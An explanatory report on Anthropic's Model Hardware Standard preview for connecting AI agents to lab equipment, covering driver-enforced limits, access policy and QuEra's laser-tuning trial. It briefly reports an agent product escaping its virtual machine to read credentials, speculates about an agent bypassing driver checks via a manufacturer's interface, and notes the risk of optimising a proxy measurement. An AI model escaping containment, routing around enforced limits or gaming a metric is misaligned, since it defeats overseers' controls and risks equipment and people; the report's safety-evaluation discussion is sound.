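# Safeguards and Restricted Access in Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard Preview

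## What the Model Hardware Standard is and how it limits a device

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a specification for connecting AI agents to physical equipment such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid handlers, which pipette samples automatically. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through tools to complete a task. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opened MHS on 27 August 2026 as a research preview, which only accepted applicants may use. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after building safety evaluations with the first laboratories and manufacturers. Any model, not only Claude, can use MHS with any device that has a programmable interface, which lets other software send the device commands.

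The specification is not public. Public information about it comes from Anthropic's announcement, companies and laboratories that used early versions, and press interviews. These accounts agree on the main parts of the design but leave open several details that matter for safety.

### Why laboratory devices are hard to connect

Measuring the protein in a biological sample takes several machines, which must handle the sample in a set order. Researchers usually write custom code to coordinate them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) explains that each machine has its own application programming interface (API), the set of commands its maker lets other software send. One machine may support only Python and another only Java. Neuroscience equipment can be even harder to coordinate. MBF Bioscience, which is adding MHS to its microscope software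 ScanImage, describes experiments that combine a laser-scanning microscope with video systems and with hardware that delivers stimuli and rewards to an animal.

Arco Bast is a postdoctoral scientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, a biomedical research centre of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, quotes Bast as saying that without a common interface, even a camera and a microscope stage need custom software between them, and each further device adds complexity. If every pair among *n* devices needed its own link, a laboratory would have to write *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 21 for seven devices. With a common interface, it would write one driver per device, or seven. Few rigs need every pair of devices to communicate, so 21 is an upper bound, but the gap widens with each instrument.

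Anthropic says integration usually takes weeks or months and that MHS cuts this to hours or minutes. Early users' times were at the slow end of the claimed hours-or-minutes range or beyond it. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the launch by the IT company noze, reports about eight hours for one setup at Carnegie Mellon University and just under a week for six instruments at the University of Washington. Both times include writing the drivers.

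Alek Kemeny, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, says in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) that some equipment has no programming interface. MHS cannot help with such equipment until the manufacturer adds one. Much of what an operator knows about a machine also exists only in a paper manual or in the operator's head, where software cannot read it.

Anthropic's announcement goes too far in stating that until now there has been no standardised way to integrate such devices. SiLA 2, a communication standard for laboratory instruments, has existed since 2018, and factories have OPC UA, a comparable standard for industrial equipment. noze points to both and considers MHS new in a narrower sense, because its description of a device is meant for an AI model to read and includes the physical constraints and safety limits.

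### Origin at Janelia

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had formed partnerships with HHMI and the Allen Institute, another biology research organisation. HHMI was to develop agents at Janelia that connect experimental knowledge to scientific instruments and analysis software, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic partners with leading research institutes to tackle biology's data bottleneck*. Anthropic says MHS began as a collaboration with Janelia but gives no starting date.

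The technical idea came from Bast, who works in Janelia's Spruston lab. noze describes it as a single dictionary, a table of names and current values, held in memory that several programs share. The table holds the stage's position, the camera's status and the laser's power. A program that needs the stage's position can read it from the table without going through the manufacturer's software. Adding a device means adding entries to the table, without linking the device to each existing program.

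A working version of MHS existed well before the August launch. *Holding the Light* (2026), an account by the quantum computer maker QuEra, dates the company's use of MHS to the spring.

### From a command to a working device

The central component of MHS is the driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a device, as a printer driver does. An MHS driver accepts a small set of standard commands. A "read" command returns a value, such as the current temperature, and a "write" command sets one, such as the target temperature. The driver converts these commands into the format the manufacturer's interface requires, so an agent can use the same two commands on a microscope and on a robotic arm.

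The driver also presents the device on the network in a standard format, so agents and other devices can find it without a separate translator program for each pair. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* shows how a programmer uses this in Strands Robots, a software library through which Amazon Web Services supports MHS. In the library's pre-release version, a user selects MHS with one line of configuration, and a real or simulated robot can then appear on an MHS network. Networking in Strands Robots is off until the user switches it on for a particular robot. Whether MHS itself requires such a step for every device is not public.

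An experienced operator knows things about a device that its commands don't include. Anthropic gives the example of a robotic arm's weight, which matters for moving the arm safely but may not be in the control code. MHS drivers therefore contain tags, where a user can write such facts in ordinary language. Users who prefer not to write the tags can instead talk to an agent, which asks about the setup and fills them in.

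The driver generates a reference file from the tags that describes what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. An agent that has never used the device reads this file first. Anthropic says the file contains everything the agent needs to know to operate the device, but this is true only if the person who wrote the tags left out nothing important.

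The agent can then control the device by three routes:

- the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard of 2024 for connecting AI models to software tools and data, which lets a model call on a device much as it would call on a search tool;
- the command line, where the agent enters text commands as a person would at a terminal;
- code files, programs that string together driver commands for one or more devices.

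Anthropic describes MCP as one of the three routes, and Buntz follows that description. Forlini reports that MHS is "built on" MCP, but Anthropic's account is more reliable because it is first-hand.

### Why an agent may write a script and step aside

Some equipment needs commands faster than a model can issue them if it reasons before each one. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) recalls that researchers long considered language models too slow to control machines in real time, and argues that newer models have begun to remove this obstacle. Even so, a feedback loop that corrects a laser within microseconds is too fast for a model to reason about each correction. Long experiments are difficult for a different reason, because an agent would have to pay attention to thousands of identical steps.

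Code files deal with both. In a test Anthropic describes, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how far the beam had moved, and adjusted it again. After enough rounds, it wrote what it had learned into a deterministic script, which follows fixed rules and runs without an AI model making decisions. From then on, a single command aligned the laser. Claude also wrote and tested the program that restores QuEra's lasers after a disturbance, and that program now runs without AI.

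The change mostly improves safety. An engineer can read a script before it runs, test it, and keep a record of every revision, none of which is possible with decisions a model has yet to make. But a script handles only the situations its code covers, and if the code contains an error, the machine repeats it at full speed for as long as the script runs. Limits on the device therefore still matter after the agent has finished. According to Anthropic, these scripts consist of driver commands, so a check inside the driver would apply to them as well.

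### Telling a model about a limit and enforcing it

A declared limit is a bound on a device's operation that is written into its driver. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a manufacturer restricting the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robotic arm. Laboratories can also set limits, such as the cap on laser strength mentioned by SiliconANGLE, which prevents damage to samples that are sensitive to light.

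When such a limit appears in the reference file, the model reads it as text. It will usually comply, as it does with other instructions, but nothing guarantees this. Over a long task, the model may lose track of the limit or apply it to the wrong machine, and a user may ask for something that conflicts with the limit.

The driver enforces the limits without relying on the model's compliance. It compares each requested value with the declared limit and passes the command to the device only if the value is within that limit. The check applies regardless of which model sent the command or whether the model had read the file.

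Interlocks and emergency stops work alongside declared limits. An interlock blocks an action until a required condition holds. For example, a laser will not fire until its enclosure door is closed. An emergency stop halts the equipment completely, regardless of any waiting commands.

QuEra gives the clearest public statement that MHS enforces all three, writing that this happens "at the hardware interface, independent of the model". Anthropic's announcement mentions limits that "will be enforced" but does not specify which component enforces them. Strands Agents writes that devices declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, and that agents operate within them "by default". Users can normally change a default, and no published document explains who can change this one.

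QuEra and Amazon are both partners in the preview, so neither statement is an outside assessment. noze counts only one published check of safe behaviour, in which the system at Carnegie Mellon blocked six deliberately created faults before any device moved. According to Strands Agents, Anthropic and Janelia are still validating the design.

It is also unclear how a limit written in a tag becomes a check in the driver. A driver can compare two numbers, such as 95 and 60, but only a model can interpret a sentence like "take care when the tray is full". A user who writes a limit as free text might reasonably believe the driver will enforce it, when the driver only passes the text on as advice. The specification may well provide separate numerical fields for limits, but the public descriptions do not mention any.

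A check in the driver protects a device only from commands that pass through the driver. The manufacturer's original interface may still be available on the same computer, and an agent with command-line access might find it, perhaps while trying to get past an error. TNW cites its earlier report that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent product, could escape the virtual machine meant to contain it and read credentials on a Mac. That case involved no laboratory equipment and does not show that MHS has the same flaw, but it is a reason to test the limits against an agent that looks for other routes, as well as one that sends an incorrect value.

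### An illustration: the incubator

In a hypothetical case, an incubator, a cabinet that keeps cell cultures at a steady temperature, has an MHS driver that declares a range of 4 to 60 °C. An agent running an experiment needs a different machine to heat DNA to 95 °C, but sends the command to the incubator by mistake. The driver checks the requested temperature against the declared range and refuses the command because 95 °C is too high. The incubator stays at its previous setting.

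Suppose next that the incubator holds human cells, which grow at about 37 °C, and the agent sets it to 60 °C. The driver passes the command on because the value is within the range, the incubator heats to 60 °C as instructed, and the cells die. The range describes only what the incubator can safely do, regardless of what is inside it.

The laboratory could declare a narrower range for this experiment, such as 35 to 39 °C, but it would then have to widen the range for the next one. Somebody would need permission to edit the limits, and each edit could introduce an error. A narrow range also wouldn't prevent a correct temperature from being held for too short a time. Problems between devices are even harder to prevent. A robotic arm can stay within its own speed limit and still strike the incubator's closed door. Preventing that requires an interlock that depends on the state of the door, and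 somebody has to think of it in advance.

The dead culture is an accident, meaning unintended harm caused by an agent's mistake. A milder case occurred at Genentech, a biotechnology company, where Claude mistook errors caused by bubbles for software failures and, as Buntz reports, responded in a way that produced more foam. Declared limits can prevent some accidents, mainly those in which a command would make the device do something it should never do.

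Limits of this kind do much less against misuse, in which a person deliberately directs an agent or device to cause harm. An incubator set to 37 °C may hold a harmless cell line or a dangerous pathogen, and the driver receives the same command in both cases. A person who controls the equipment may also be able to rewrite the limits. Anthropic treats misuse as separate work and says it is developing a "physical safety roadmap" to extend its usage safeguards and their enforcement to physical equipment.

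### What is not public

Two days after the launch, on 29 August 2026, noze found no official MHS repository on Anthropic's GitHub account, only third-party projects that had sprung up in response to the news. One of them stated openly that its developers were waiting for the real specification. Four documents were missing:

- the text of the specification, which would show whether a driver must enforce a declared limit or merely may, and what an agent can do after a refusal;
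- the licence, which would set the terms on which others can use and alter the standard;
- a conformance suite, a set of tests to establish whether a driver sold as compatible with MHS really refuses the commands it should;
- a written security model, which would identify who can change a limit, how a device recognises an authorised agent, and which attacks the design should withstand.

None of the four seems to have been released since. On 20 November, Anthropic's announcement still described the open-source release as a future step, and no sign of a release had appeared by early December 2026.

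## Who got access in August 2026, and Anthropic's reasons

During development, Anthropic shared MHS with a "handful" of laboratories and hardware manufacturers in biotechnology, robotics, quantum computing and other fields. The group included companies, two universities and a research institute. The results Anthropic published at the launch came from these early testers and predate the research preview. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened the preview to a first group of research laboratories and advanced manufacturers, and invited organisations in any industry to join a waitlist.

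### The sixteen named organisations

Anthropic names sixteen organisations that have used MHS, are adding it to their products or are considering doing so.

| Role | Organisation | Work with MHS as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and other users | Genentech (biotechnology company) | Automated a test that measures protein in a sample |
| | University of Washington, Baker and Pinglay labs | Monitored instruments remotely and supervised DNA copying |
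| | Carnegie Mellon University | Ran experiments on how a response changes with dose |
| | HHMI Janelia Research Campus | Coordinated microscopy equipment |
| | QuEra (quantum computer maker) | Stabilised lasers |
| | Tetsuwan Scientific (laboratory automation company) | Ran DNA tests for a study of pollution in a Californian creek |
| Equipment and software vendors | Amazon Web Services | Is adding support to its Strands Robots library |
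| | Automata | Is adding support to its laboratory automation platform |
| | Danaher | Is exploring uses in instruments and autonomous laboratories |
| | Doosan Robotics | Is testing MHS with its robotic arms |
| | MBF Bioscience | Is building a driver for its microscope software |
| | QIAGEN | Has a trial version on a machine that purifies DNA and RNA |
| | Tecan | Is adding support to its liquid handlers |
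| | Universal Robots | Had early access and plans to add support |
| Developer platforms | Hugging Face | Is adding support to LeRobot, its robotics library |
| | Raspberry Pi | Is enabling MHS on several products after tests with a camera |

Thirteen of the sixteen are companies, and their commitments vary. Tecan is already adding MHS to a product line, while Danaher has promised only to explore it. Anthropic doesn't say which of the sixteen are in the first preview group, or whether that group has other members. Amazon's team says it is taking part, and it will give other participants a private, pre-release version of Strands Robots throughout the preview.

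The list includes no regulator, safety certifier or independent AI evaluator. Anthropic may be consulting such bodies privately, but if it isn't, every organisation helping to write the safety evaluations wants to use MHS or sell products that support it.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give admission criteria, partners' obligations or an end date, though applicants may receive terms privately. Of these, the obligations matter most for safety, especially any duty to report accidents. If an agent drives a robotic arm into a plate reader and the laboratory has no duty to report it, Anthropic may never learn of the collision.

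Strands Agents links the application process to the safety work, saying that access is by application while Anthropic and Janelia validate the design. This suggests that access will widen after the validation, but Strands Agents doesn't say what result would count as success. No public report of wider access seems to have appeared since August. Anthropic could have admitted applicants from the waitlist without announcing it, so the number of organisations using MHS in December 2026 is unknown.

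### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic's main stated reason for starting with a limited group is to work with partners to "build safety evaluations and develop best practices for AI systems operating physical equipment". A safety evaluation tests how a system behaves, such as whether an agent stops when a sensor fails. SiliconANGLE reports instead that the early users will help develop safety features, which are different because an evaluation can expose a weakness without fixing it. Anthropic also says it will use the preview to strengthen protections, but it doesn't specify which ones.

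Anthropic also says the standard itself needs more work before an open release. Anthropic names hardware without a programming interface as one gap, and hopes to cover more of the devices that developers build on. These gaps limit what MHS can connect to, but they would not by themselves make an early release dangerous.

Anthropic's last reason is that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, so its "spatial and physical reasoning have limitations that still require expert oversight". Anthropic cites Claude's mistake over bubbles at Genentech as an example.

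Anthropic had published measurements of some of these limitations seven weeks before the launch. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models from several companies operated robots, most of them simulated. In one test, each model made 200 attempts at kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, by moving a simulated robotic arm step by step using camera images and force readings. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent, with Claude Mythos Preview scoring highest.

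The researchers saw similar failures on a real robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead, wrongly classed it as out of the way and walked the dog into it. The dog's leg caught on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the dog. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging towards the glass. A declared speed limit would have slowed the dog in both cases, but it would not have prevented either error, because both models steered the dog in the wrong direction.

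Restricting MHS does not directly improve a model's weak spatial reasoning. The same model can make the same mistake through a laboratory's own code, and finishing the specification will not improve its knowledge of how liquids foam. But Berman and colleagues also found that a model's ability depends heavily on how it connects to the robot. When they gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move over the camera image to identify the object at a point and its distance, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent.

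The study concludes that safety evaluations must treat the level of access as a core part of the system. This makes a stronger case for testing MHS before release than Anthropic's announcement does. If one added tool can raise success fivefold, tests of Claude alone, or with custom code, will not reliably predict what Claude can do through MHS. The study did not use MHS, so the size of any such effect with MHS is unknown.

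Newer models may also have made the July figures out of date. Isola argues that newer models are overcoming their slowness, and that their spatial intelligence and physical understanding are improving too, citing Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra. If Isola is right, the argument from Claude's poor spatial reasoning will weaken with each new model, but the argument for evaluations will remain as strong because laboratories will give more capable agents more equipment and watch them less closely.

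### What developers can do without MHS

The restriction covers only one way of connecting an agent to a machine. Anthropic says many developers already use Claude Code, its programming agent, with individual pieces of physical equipment.

Anthropic's Project Fetch experiment tested how far an agent can get by this route. In the first phase, in August 2025, two teams of employees with no robotics expertise programmed an off-the-shelf robot dog to find and fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1. Claude could not do the job alone then, and got stuck on connecting to the robot. During the day, one robot ran towards a team, and Anthropic says the organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hurt anyone.

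*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a second phase in June 2026, this time with Claude Opus 4.7 doing the programming. A researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Code into the robot, typed an initial prompt, approved Claude's commands and told it when to go on to the next task. Claude had to connect to the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, then write programs to steer the robot, track its path and detect the ball. The researchers ran three trials.

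Both human teams had completed four of these tasks. The team without Claude took 361 minutes for the four, and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 finished the same four in an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds, about 38 times faster than the team without Claude and 19 times faster than the team with it. It finished all five tasks in just over 12 minutes on average, with about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude the year before.

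Claude could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but lacked the control to bring the ball back. The human volunteers who tried to program the fetching step also failed, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could also succeed with more time and supporting software.

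The speed ratios somewhat overstate Claude's advantage, because the people in the comparison were beginners and there were only three trials on one robot. The more important result for MHS is that Claude could now make the connection, a step it had failed at ten months earlier, as part of a 12-minute job. MHS exists largely to make that step easier, but general improvements in the models are making it easier even without MHS. The researcher approved Claude's commands, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed that check.

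Developers who want to run several machines can also use Strands Robots, which is open source and doesn't need MHS in its public version. According to Strands Agents, a developer can switch an agent from a simulated arm to a real one by changing a single argument. Agents can then discover other robots on a network, send them instructions in ordinary language and trigger an emergency stop across the whole fleet. Through Strands Robots, Amazon offers the public much of what MHS does for robots, while it tests MHS, which requires an application for access.

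The older instrument standards offer another route. A SiLA 2 instrument publishes a machine-readable description of its functions, which other software can use to control it. noze found official SiLA 2 software for Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java, with updates as recent as August 2026, so an agent that can write Python can write a program for a SiLA 2 instrument. SLAS, the professional society for laboratory automation, publishes ratings of such standards on a five-point scale. SiLA scores 4 for adoption and 3 for vendor support, but visitors to the society's website can submit ratings, so the scores reflect opinion more than the number of installed devices.

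The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS), an extension of OPC UA, gives laboratory instruments from different makers a common way to describe their functions and current state. Neither LADS nor SiLA 2 depends on Anthropic, and a developer can use either with an AI agent.

Outsiders mainly lack the reference file and the enforced limits. A laboratory that connects Claude Code to a robotic arm today has to write its own limits or rely on those the manufacturer built into the arm. The laboratory might be safer with an unfinished version of MHS than with none, but its staff might supervise an agent less carefully if they trusted limits that nobody had tested thoroughly.

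### Why a slow start could still help

When integration takes weeks, somebody has to study the machine, and fewer machines come under an agent's control. Isola similarly argues that adding AI to a robot has so far been a deliberate engineering choice that takes substantial effort, but that a general-purpose model could spread to any connected device through a software update. MHS would reduce that effort further, particularly for people who could not write an integration themselves.

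Wider use can cause more accidents even if each device is as safe as before. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent makes one serious error for every 10,000 hours of operating a device. Fifty devices running 40 hours a week would produce one such error about every five weeks, which leaves engineers time to investigate it and correct the driver. At the same rate, 5,000 devices would produce 20 errors a week.

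A small preview can miss rare faults, though. If the fifty devices ran for 14 weeks without a serious error, they would log 28,000 hours. A common statistical rule divides three by the number of error-free hours to get an upper limit on the true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that limit is about one error per 9,300 hours. At that rate, five thousand devices would produce more than 20 errors a week, so a clean preview would be weak evidence of safety at a larger scale.

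Partners can learn faster by causing faults on purpose, as the Carnegie Mellon team did, than by waiting for them, which is a good reason to centre the preview on evaluations. But partners such as Genentech and QuEra have specialists who can recognise when an agent has misunderstood a machine, and many later users will not. Evaluations tried only by specialists may miss the mistakes that a small laboratory without such specialists would make.

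The restriction can cause some delay, but probably not much. People who could not do the integration work without an easier method have to wait, while skilled developers can go ahead with the tools they have.

### How the restriction differs from that on Claude Mythos Preview

TechRadar's *Anthropic wants AI agents to control lab machines and robots* describes MHS as an experimental project that still depends on human oversight. Anthropic also restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did best in the robot arm test. According to a TechRadar headline, Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous before launching a public version. Anthropic has said nothing comparable about MHS, which it presents as unfinished.

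Withholding a model is also a stronger measure than withholding a specification. Claude models run on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners operate, so Anthropic can refuse a request or close an account. MHS is a set of instructions for building software. Once a partner has a working driver, Anthropic may have no technical means of switching it off, and outside developers can imitate the design from public descriptions, as some began to do within two days of the launch. Because MHS is open to any model, withholding it also doesn't prevent a particular model from being used with equipment.

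The two restrictions also limit users in different ways. Users without Mythos Preview had to use a weaker model, while users without MHS can still choose a strong model and have it write the connection. In the combined robotics score of Berman and colleagues, which covers many robots and tasks, Mythos Preview reached 0.389 and the older Claude Opus 4 reached 0.115. The cursor result suggests that the interface matters too, because the success rate rose from 6 to 32 per cent with the same model.

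### The commercial interest in early partners

Anthropic probably has a commercial interest in recruiting equipment makers early, though it does not give this as a reason for the preview. A hardware standard is more useful to buyers when more devices support it, and a private period gives manufacturers time to prepare drivers before the public release. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic told Forlini that the company was working with "a lot of device manufacturers" on new products with MHS already installed. He expects scientists to buy devices that work with MHS out of the box.

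Anthropic was also trying to attract scientists as customers at the time. Buntz reports that the company opened 10,000 places on a Claude plan for scientists at universities and nonprofit institutions, with standard places free for a year, and expanded a programme that gives research projects up to $50,000 in Claude credits. A scientist with a free Claude account and a microscope that supports MHS would probably try Claude first, even though the microscope would also work with another company's model.

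Some evidence points the other way. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's science partnerships, told Forlini that the company wants to keep scientists from being locked in to one vendor, and a standard that works with any model gives competitors the same access to the equipment. The number of vendors in the preview is also weak evidence of motive. A robotic arm's manufacturer is well placed to know which limits its driver should declare, so a preview designed purely for safety would have recruited many of the same companies.

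## QuEra: an agent running lasers overnight within set limits

noze considers QuEra's trial the best documented of the early MHS projects. QuEra builds quantum computers whose basic units, called qubits, are single atoms. Lasers hold the atoms in place and carry out a calculation by changing their states. In spring 2026, QuEra let Claude experiment on one laser system through MHS, partly overnight with nobody attending. Claude had two jobs: to write a program that restores the laser after a disturbance, and to tune the laser so that it runs more steadily.

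### How a laser can look right at the wrong frequency

An atom responds strongly only to light within very narrow frequency bands. If the laser drifts out of the band, its pulses no longer change the atom's state by the intended amount, which causes errors in the calculation. QuEra's laser has to hold its frequency to about one part in a trillion, like keeping the distance to the Moon fixed to within half a millimetre. Changes in temperature, vibration and pressure continually push the frequency off target.

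A feedback system detects the drift and corrects the frequency. Engineers call the laser locked while this works. No single control has both the range and the precision needed, so the laser has several. Two optical filters inside it make the coarse adjustments, and a piezo, which moves very slightly when its voltage changes, makes the fast, fine ones.

QuEra compares the laser to a ball on a see-saw, with the ball's position standing for the frequency. Dips in the see-saw represent modes, the only frequencies at which the filters let the laser run stably. A hard enough knock throws the ball into the wrong dip, and levelling the see-saw does not bring it back. The laser then runs steadily in the wrong mode and looks locked. To recover it, an operator has to push a coarse control far enough to move the laser out of that mode, ease off quickly so that it settles in the right one, and measure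 the wavelength to confirm that it has.

Noise can go unnoticed in a similar way. University of Colorado Boulder's *Tailoring record breaking laser stability* (2025) describes how researchers used strontium atoms to check a laser that seemed to be running correctly. The atoms' response showed a spike in noise, which the researchers traced to an anti-vibration device that someone had accidentally switched off.

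### The safeguards

QuEra gave Claude control of about $0.7 million of equipment on a dedicated testbed. A mistake could damage the hardware but could not interrupt a customer's calculation. QuEra deliberately placed the testbed in a working laboratory, where people walking past could disturb the laser.

QuEra's staff set safety bounds for Claude in addition to the limits that MHS drivers enforce. QuEra has not published the values of these bounds, and its accounts do not mention any command being blocked by a limit. The trial is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do within limits, but it does not measure how well the limits work.

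Engineers also defined the task and decided what would count as proof. In a press release, QuEra (2026) says they "reviewed every step". Claude ran hundreds of cycles overnight without supervision, so the engineers presumably reviewed many of those steps afterwards. A later review can keep a faulty program out of a customer's machine, but it cannot stop a damaging command as it is sent. Protection during the overnight run came from the bounds, the device limits and Claude's own caution.

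Evgeny Ostroumov, the laser specialist on the project, more than once caught Claude before it put effort into something that looked right but was wrong. Six weeks before the MHS launch, QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* (2026) had warned about the same problem in software, where an agent's change can look reasonable without having been checked against the real system. QuEra's rules require an agent to report which commands it ran, what passed, what failed and what it left unchecked. They also require a person's approval for some actions and are stricter for code closer to the hardware. QuEra wrote the rules for its code repository and does not say whether they also governed the laser trial.

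As a further safeguard, the relocking program reports success only if two separate measurements agree. The first is the signal from an optical cavity, a set of mirrors in which light builds up only at certain frequencies. This signal confirms that the laser has locked, but the laser may have locked in the wrong mode. The second is the laser's absolute wavelength, which does not match the target if the laser is in the wrong mode.

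### How Claude wrote the relocking program

QuEra already had a recovery script. A laser engineer, a software engineer, an algorithm designer and a tester had written it by hand, copying the steps a person takes at the bench. According to noze, it worked 58 per cent of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. When it failed, an expert had to do the job, which took 5 to 10 minutes and sometimes meant driving to the laboratory at night.

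For the new program, QuEra divided the work among four fresh instances of Claude. The first suggested a way to make recovery faster or more reliable, and the second wrote the change into the script. The third ran the script on the real laser and logged each step, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. By morning, the script recovered the laser in about six seconds and succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts.

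Most of the gain came from restructuring the script. The old script ran the same sequence every time, while Claude's version reads the instruments first and bases its next action on the readings. If the frequency has barely moved, the script adjusts only one or two controls.

Anthropic and QuEra give different figures for how long the older script took to write. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, published by elmerdata.ai, points out that Anthropic's announcement gives several months, while QuEra's post gives two to three weeks. QuEra's press release also gives two to three weeks. Both figures could be right if Anthropic counted labour and QuEra counted calendar time. Four people working for two to three weeks put in 8 to 12 person-weeks, or roughly two to three months of one person's work. Neither company offers this explanation, and QuEra's figure is safer to use because the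 company gives it in two of its publications.

The difference changes how much time Claude seems to have saved. QuEra says its pilot with Claude also took weeks to get running. That is a large saving compared with several months, but may be no saving on the first laser setup if the comparison is with two to three weeks. The clearer gain at that stage was the new script, which was much faster and more reliable than the old one.

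### The relocking test

QuEra then tested the finished script with no agent involved. Engineers caused seven types of disturbance, with 100 timed trials of each, and gave the script no information about what had gone wrong. The disturbances included a blocked beam, mechanical vibration, electrical noise, and small and large frequency jumps.

The script returned the laser to its target in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3 per cent. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the disturbance had left the wavelength unchanged, and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults, in which the wavelength had jumped far away. In the other five trials, the script correctly reported that it had failed. The laser was back on target before the next trial began, though QuEra does not say how.

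The script never reported success with the laser in the wrong mode. This may matter more than the success rate, because an operator can deal with a known failure, while a false report of success would let the computer keep running with a laser at the wrong frequency. QuEra's planned machines will run some programs for hours or days, and a laser fault partway through could ruin the result.

A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the success rate. With *p* = 695/700, *n* = 700 and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula, which suits proportions close to 100 per cent, gives

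(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.990 ± 0.007,

or about 98.3 to 99.7 per cent. This range applies to these seven types of fault, in equal numbers, on this testbed. A machine in service will meet them in different proportions and will also meet faults outside the seven types, such as a worn-out component. noze describes the test disturbances as the "same randomised set" as before, which suggests that Claude had already practised on similar faults.

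The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful here because QuEra traces all five misses to one condition of the test rig. It does not describe that condition, but says the script's logic was not at fault. The true success rate could be higher than the test suggests if the condition is rare in real machines, or lower if it is common. QuEra also does not say which fault types the misses belonged to. If all five fell in one type, the script's success rate for that type was 95 per cent, with an interval of about 89 to 98 per cent.

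The laser also jumped to a wrong mode on its own 43 times during the weeks of the pilot, and QuEra says every recovery was automatic. The rule of thumb for a run without failures is to divide three by the number of trials, which gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the true failure rate. These faults were more realistic than the staged ones, but it is less clear what fixed them. QuEra credits the AI agent in its press release, and Claude was still developing the script during the pilot, so earlier versions of the script may have handled some of the faults.

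### Tuning the laser

The tuning work aimed to make the laser quieter and less likely to lose its lock in the first place. Twelve settings determine how the feedback system responds to an error, and changing one affects the best values of the others. A specialist usually tunes them by eye in 15 to 30 minutes, and can miss a problem in one part of the noise spectrum while quietening another.

Claude adjusted the settings, recalculated the whole noise spectrum after each change, and used the result to choose the next. It made about 12,500 such evaluations. Whenever a setting made the laser lose its lock, the tuning procedure detected the loss and restored the earlier setting. None of the evaluations made the laser jump to another mode.

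Unlike a declared limit, automatic reversal lets the device act and then undoes the result. Reversal suits this laser because losing the lock does no lasting damage. It would not help after a robotic arm has hit something or an agent has used up a sample.

QuEra then left the laser running unattended on Claude's settings for about 19 hours, and it never lost its lock. Before the tuning, it lost the lock 1.6 times an hour, which would have meant about 30 losses over the same period. A single run can't show that the problem is gone for good, but by the same rule of thumb, the new rate is probably below one loss every six hours.

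QuEra also compared Claude's settings with those of an experienced specialist. According to noze, the specialist retuned the laser from scratch without seeing Claude's result, and the team measured both versions with a phase noise analyser, which Claude's tuning could not influence. This check was valuable because an agent that optimises one measurement for thousands of rounds may improve that measurement without improving the laser.

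The specialist's settings and Claude's gave indistinguishable results across most of the measured range. They differed mainly at a resonance near 220 kHz, where the specialist's settings made the feedback add noise to the laser. Claude found this hidden fault, and its settings reduced the noise there about a thousandfold. That accounts for most of the drop in a measure related to the spread of the laser's frequency, from 58 kHz with the specialist's settings to 21 kHz with Claude's.

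The analyser is independent of the tuning, but QuEra's engineers were testing their own system. QuEra says the result measures the noise the qubits experience, though its accounts include no test on atoms. Max Frankel, a graduate student who worked on the strontium experiment in Colorado, says that atomic measurement "should have the final word" on the noise of the laser used there. A similar test at QuEra would show whether the quieter laser also makes calculations more accurate.

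The published figures for the overall noise reduction also differ:

| What was measured | Before, or specialist's settings | Claude's settings | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual error, in Anthropic's announcement | 15.7 mV | 1.55 mV | About 10 times |
| Residual frequency noise, in QuEra's account | Not given | Not given | 5 times |
| Frequency spread on the independent instrument | 58 kHz | 21 kHz | About 2.8 times |

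The tenfold and fivefold figures probably differ because they measure different things. The tenfold figure describes a time-averaged voltage inside the feedback system, which Claude was trying to reduce. The fivefold figure describes the laser's frequency and may cover a different part of the noise spectrum. elmerdata.ai also suggests that the companies may be describing different quantities, but notes that Anthropic does not say so.

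The figures might also come from different runs. The tenfold result took 363 experiments over 16 unattended hours. QuEra separately describes one unattended overnight run at a second wavelength, which left the laser about ten times quieter. If these were the same run, the tenfold and fivefold figures would describe the laser at different wavelengths. The independent measurement is better than either figure for a comparison with expert work, because Claude was not optimising it.

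The run at the second wavelength is also the best evidence that the method saves time. Claude worked out the new settings in one night, which QuEra says normally takes weeks, and the settings passed every acceptance test. QuEra does not report an independent measurement at this wavelength.

### AI in development and AI in operation

Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* reports recovery "99.3% of the time without human intervention". The finished relocking script runs without an AI model, so this figure measures the reliability of a program that an agent wrote.

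The tuning work still involves Claude, although QuEra plans to turn that work into a standalone tool. As of August 2026, QuEra had tested the relocking script only on the testbed and planned to move it to live machines next.

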